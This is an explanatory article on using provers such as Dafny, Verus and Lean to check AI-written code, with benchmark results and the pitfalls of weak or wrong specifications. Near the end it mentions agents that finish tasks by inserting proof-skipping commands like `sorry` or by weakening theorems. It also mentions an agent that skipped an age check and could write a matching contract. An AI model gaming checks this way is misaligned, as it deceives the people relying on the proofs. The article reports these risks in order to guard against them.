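A mathematical proof can replace much of the work of checking code if someone has written a specification of exactly what the code should do. Models have become very good at writing these proofs. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* that Claude Opus 5.5 proved about a thousand short programs correct, at a typical cost of $1.20 per proof. Models are much worse at writing specifications, and a prover that works from a wrong specification can approve a wrong fix.

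### What a prover checks

Formal verification means proving that code meets its contract for every permitted input, as AutoProof tried to do in the Eiffel experiment. Dafny is a programming language designed for this. In a Dafny contract, `requires` introduces a precondition (what must be true of the inputs) and `ensures` introduces a postcondition (what must be true of the result). Here is the earlier bank-deposit example as a Dafny routine, with a less obvious bug:

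```dafny
method Deposit(balance: int, amount: int) returns (updated: int)
  requires amount > 0
  ensures updated == balance + amount
{
  if amount <= 10000 {
    updated := balance + amount;
  } else {
    updated := balance + 10000;
  }
}
```

The code never credits more than 10,000 per deposit, perhaps because someone forgot to remove an old limit. A test that deposits 50 into an account holding 100 gets 150 and passes, and so does a test that deposits exactly 10,000. Each test checks one balance and one deposit, and only a deposit above 10,000 reveals the bug.

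A prover instead treats `balance` and `amount` as unknowns and checks the postcondition on each path through the routine:

- For amounts up to 10,000, the postcondition becomes balance + amount = balance + amount, which is always true.
- For larger amounts, it becomes balance + 10,000 = balance + amount. That is true only if the amount is 10,000, which is impossible on this path.

Dafny therefore rejects the routine and points to the postcondition it could not prove. If the programmer replaces the whole body with `updated := balance + amount;`, only the first equation remains, and Dafny accepts the routine for every balance and every positive amount.

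Loops take more work to verify because they can run any number of times. The programmer has to supply an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after every round. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a loop that adds the whole numbers from 1 to *n*, which should produce *n*(*n* + 1)/2. The invariant is that after *i* rounds the running total is *i*(*i* + 1)/2. The prover checks that one more round preserves this, and when the loop ends with *i* = *n*, the postcondition follows. Finding invariants is much of the work of verification, and models can now do most of it for short programs.

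### Meyer's proposal

Meyer wants models to propose both the code and the contract, and a prover to check whether the code satisfies the contract. The programmer and the model specify a little, implement a little and run the prover. When a proof fails, they correct the code, the contract or both. This resembles ordinary debugging, with failed proofs in place of failed tests. The method would stop small error rates in the code from multiplying across a large system, though errors in the contracts could still add up.

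He divides software into three categories by how much a failure matters:

- Acute software is mission-critical, and a malfunction could cause a catastrophe.
- Business software is the mass of programs that companies depend on. It has to work, but the consequences of failure are less serious.
- Casual software includes website scripts and a program for planning a dance club.

Meyer accepts unverified AI code for casual programs, and he expects acute projects that already use formal verification to keep their own methods. His proposal is aimed mainly at business software, where he says verification is rare because formal requirements are as hard to write as programs and, in practice, nobody gets the specification and the code right in one attempt. In 2025, he considered AI's potential to help with invariants largely unrealised.

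### How well models write proofs

Progress since then has been fast. Shefer, Engel and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet simple programs with their contracts and asked it for the missing proofs (*Can LLMs Enable Verification in Mainstream Programming?*, 2025). It succeeded at least once in five runs on 86% of the programs in Dafny, but only 45% in Verus, a verifier for Rust. On DafnyBench, a larger set of 782 programs with the invariants removed, the original study's best result was about 68%, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026). In June 2026, Breen and colleagues reached 92.7% by repeatedly returning the prover's error messages to the model.

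The sharpest drop from writing code to proving it correct was on VeriContest, a set of about 1,000 programming-contest problems in Rust. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (*VeriContest*, May 2026) found that GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.5% of the problems. Given the correct code and specification, it produced an acceptable proof on the first attempt for only 13.8%. With up to ten rounds of correction, it produced acceptable proofs for 48.5% of a sample of 200 problems.

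By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had proved the whole set. Serbanuta and colleagues translated the programs and specifications into 1,325 theorems in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs. Agents could test their proofs without limit but had at most 40 official checks per theorem. No theorem needed more than seven of these checks, and 71% of the proofs passed on the first. The median proof took 3.4 minutes. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, then proved all 50 of the theorems that had taken Opus longest, even at its lowest effort setting.

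Part of the improvement came from the extra tools and attempts. To reduce their effect, the researchers also tested Opus 5.5 in Verus, without tools and with at most ten attempts, on the 50 problems with the longest known proofs. It proved 49 of them, 18 on the first attempt. The known Verus proofs had been public since May, so the model might have seen them in training, but no Lean proofs of the theorems existed before this work.

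Contest programs are short, with a median of 33 lines. In August, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave agents a harder task in *Vero*, writing both the code and the proofs for 43 multi-module software projects. The best agent proved every specification in 27 projects, while ten remained unsolved by any model tested. The unsolved projects often involved properties that depend on several modules. Agents tended to work on each specification separately instead of building up intermediate results they could reuse.

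Agents have verified larger systems with people directing them. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a proof about the core of xv6, a small operating system used for teaching. The proof took 102 days, at least 6,058 prompts from the two authors (about 60 a day), and less than $3,000 in Claude subscriptions, plus the cost of rented computers. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), agents wrote proofs of about 5,100 theorems for encryption code.

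Companies used formal verification before language models could help with it. *Dissect-and-Restore* (Wang, Guanciale and colleagues, 2025) cites Amazon's use of Dafny for authentication services and Microsoft's use of a similar language for cryptographic libraries. Asymptotic, the company behind the October result on VeriContest, has used its prover on software for the Solana blockchain since June. The company doesn't yet know how far its benchmark results carry over to customers' code, where someone has to write each specification from scratch.

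### A correct proof of the wrong property

A prover checks code against a specification, but it can't check whether the specification matches what its writer intended. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should sort a list. Suppose the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, because nothing in an empty list is out of order. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input.

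The same thing can happen with a bug fix. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) discusses a bug in the Python library matplotlib that cut off part of a histogram. The fix has to calculate a box around all the plotted points. If the specification required only that every point lie inside the box, a box a thousand times too large would satisfy it. The study's specification therefore also requires each side of the box to touch a point.

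A specification can also express the wrong intention precisely. The agent that skipped the video site's age check could write a contract that lets an account without a birth date watch any film. Its patch would meet that contract, so a prover would accept it.

A high verification rate can therefore mean very little. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier method of writing programs in Dafny. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs for one set of exercises, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition. For these programs, Dafny checked such things as whether they would eventually stop, but not whether their answers were right. The example program in the prompt had no postcondition either, so the result reflects the method more than the model's ability.

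The researchers' own system requires postconditions that refer to a separate specification. Even so, 11.5% of its fully verified Rust programs failed hidden tests on one benchmark, and 14.8% on another. Weak specifications are the obvious explanation, but errors in the tests or in the translation from Dafny to Rust could also have caused some of the failures.

### How good are model-written specifications?

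On VeriContest, GPT-5.5 wrote a correct specification for 57.2% of the problems, far below its score for writing code. Other studies report lower rates, partly because specifications are hard to grade. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked models for specifications of 164 short exercises, then had a model try to prove that each one accepted known correct results. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, succeeded on 28%. But a proof can fail because the specification is bad or because the prover is weak, and the same model completed the proofs for only 30% of specifications written by experts. The 28% figure therefore probably greatly understates the quality of the model's specifications.

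Bug repair adds another difficulty, because the model usually sees faulty code while it writes the specification. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a problem description and a C program without saying whether the program was correct. If the program is incorrect, a good specification should make the proof fail. With GPT-5.5's specifications, the prover accepted only 33 of 903 incorrect programs (3.7%). In 27 of those 33 cases, the specification matched the faulty code instead of the description.

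That miss rate is far lower than those of the AI reviewers in the previous section, although the programs were different. But the prover also accepted only 126 of 500 correct programs, so a team using this check would discard about three quarters of its good code. Most of the rejections of faulty programs were uninformative, because only 26% of those programs received a specification that the researchers could classify as faithful to the description. The models ran with their reasoning mode off, which may have lowered the results.

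*SWE-Proof* comes closest to everyday bug fixing. Ma and colleagues wrote formal specifications for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and tested Claude Opus 4.8 with different kinds of help:

| What the agent received | Patches that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| The task only | 85.0% |
| A prover, with instructions to write its own specification | 83.8% to 85.6% |
| The location of the fix | 88.2% |
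| A prover and a correct formal specification | 94.0% to 96.2% |
| A correct specification in structured English | 97.8% |

The ranges cover three provers. Writing and proving its own specification did not help the agent, but being given a correct one helped a lot. The English version did at least as well on the tests, so much of the benefit probably came from the information in the specification rather than the proof. The researchers had seen the developers' patch and the hidden tests when they prepared the specifications, so the specifications could answer questions that a vague bug report leaves open.

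In a stricter check, auditing models looked for inputs on which patches that had passed the tests behaved differently from the developers' own. They found such inputs for nearly a third of the patches written with no help and about 18% of those written from the English specification. With a formal specification, almost all the patches that passed the tests also passed a proof and a comparison between the proved code and the patch. Because this check differs from the audit, the gap between English and formal specifications is uncertain. Some differences from the developers' patch may also be harmless.

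When the agent had to write a specification from the bug report alone, 46% to 61% of its specifications passed an audit. The most common failure was leaving out part of the task. For example, if a fix involved two functions, the specification might describe one correctly and ignore the other. The auditors were language models, so these rates are estimates.

### Reading the specification instead of the code

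Once a prover has accepted a patch, a reviewer can read the contract instead of the code. This saves no reading for the deposit routine, because the contract is longer than the repaired code. It saves only a little for contest problems, where the median specification has 26 lines and the median program has 33.

Reading the specification is less work than reading the code when the result is easy to describe but the method is complicated. Wang, Guanciale and colleagues give the example of finding the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list. The specification says that some stretch of the list has the returned sum and no stretch has a larger one. A reviewer can check those two statements without following the algorithm. The researchers advise people to keep specifications simple even when that makes the proof harder, since models can do the extra work.

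The same contract can also be used to check many patches. If a team later rewrites `Deposit` to run faster, nobody has to review the contract again, and checking the new code takes almost no work. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) describes a related method in which agents write a faster program and prove it equivalent to the old one, so the old program serves as the specification. Bug fixes benefit less from reusing a specification, because a fix has to change what the program does. If the code had had a complete contract and a proof, it would not have contained the bug, so someone usually has to write or correct a specification as part of the fix.

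People can find specifications hard to judge. In the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, programmers struggled to recognise incorrect assertions, and a postcondition is the same kind of statement. Even after experts had reviewed the VeriContest specifications, Xie and colleagues found 60 incomplete postconditions by running them on deliberately wrong results. One was for a function that returns the first and last positions of a number in a list, or −1 for both if the number is missing. The postcondition accepted −9 and −8.

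Another check translates the specification back into English. In *claimcheck*, one model describes what a contract guarantees without seeing the original request, and a second model compares this description with the request. On small textbook programs in Dafny, the tool caught 94.5% of the mismatches and accepted 91.7% of the faithful contracts. Every mismatched contract had passed Dafny's verification. Amster and colleagues also tried a version in which the second model also saw the contract. That version's advantage over a single well-instructed model almost disappeared when they used the strongest judge. A developer could also read the English description, but it may contain errors because a model wrote it.

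### What proofs leave out

Most existing code has no formal specification. A model can derive one from the code, but it may then describe bugs as intended behaviour. A proof about a large project must also account for all the functions that the changed code calls. Ma and colleagues avoided this by stating assumptions about the unchanged functions and testing those assumptions with many inputs. If an assumption is false, the proof may not apply to the real program. The provers also checked a version of each patch written in their own languages, and models judged whether it matched the Python code. If a model judged wrongly, the proof may not apply to that code.

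Some requirements are hard to express as a contract. When the same researchers extended their method to 266 Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro, 22 of them failed with every prover, mostly because the patch only renamed or moved code. VeriContest leaves out problems that need decimal arithmetic because Verus offers too little support for it. A contract is also unlikely to capture whether an error message is helpful or a page is easy to use.

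A specification can include speed, but people often leave it out. The system built by Breen and colleagues produced verified programs for 75 of 100 easy contest problems. Only 32 passed the original tests, and the other 43 ran out of time or memory. The specifications covered the answer but not the running time, so the agent could choose a slow method that was easy to prove correct. Translating the programs into Python also caused some of the delay.

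Proof tools can reject correct code. Dafny, for example, often needs help proving facts that are obvious to a person, such as that two descriptions of the same part of a list are equal. Proof languages also have commands that skip a step. In Lean, `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, and `{:verify false}` tells Dafny not to check a piece of code. An agent could use these commands to finish a task, so research systems search for them and reject any result that contains them. Agents can also weaken the theorem itself, so the encryption project still considers careful human review of theorem statements essential.

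A proof depends on the software that checks it. Dafny and Verus rely on an automatic solver, and other people can't recheck a Verus result without Verus. Anyone can recheck a Lean proof file, but the proofs for the Rust programs apply to Lean translations of those programs. Serbanuta and colleagues ran 105 of the translated programs on 19,555 test cases, and the results matched those of the original programs every time.
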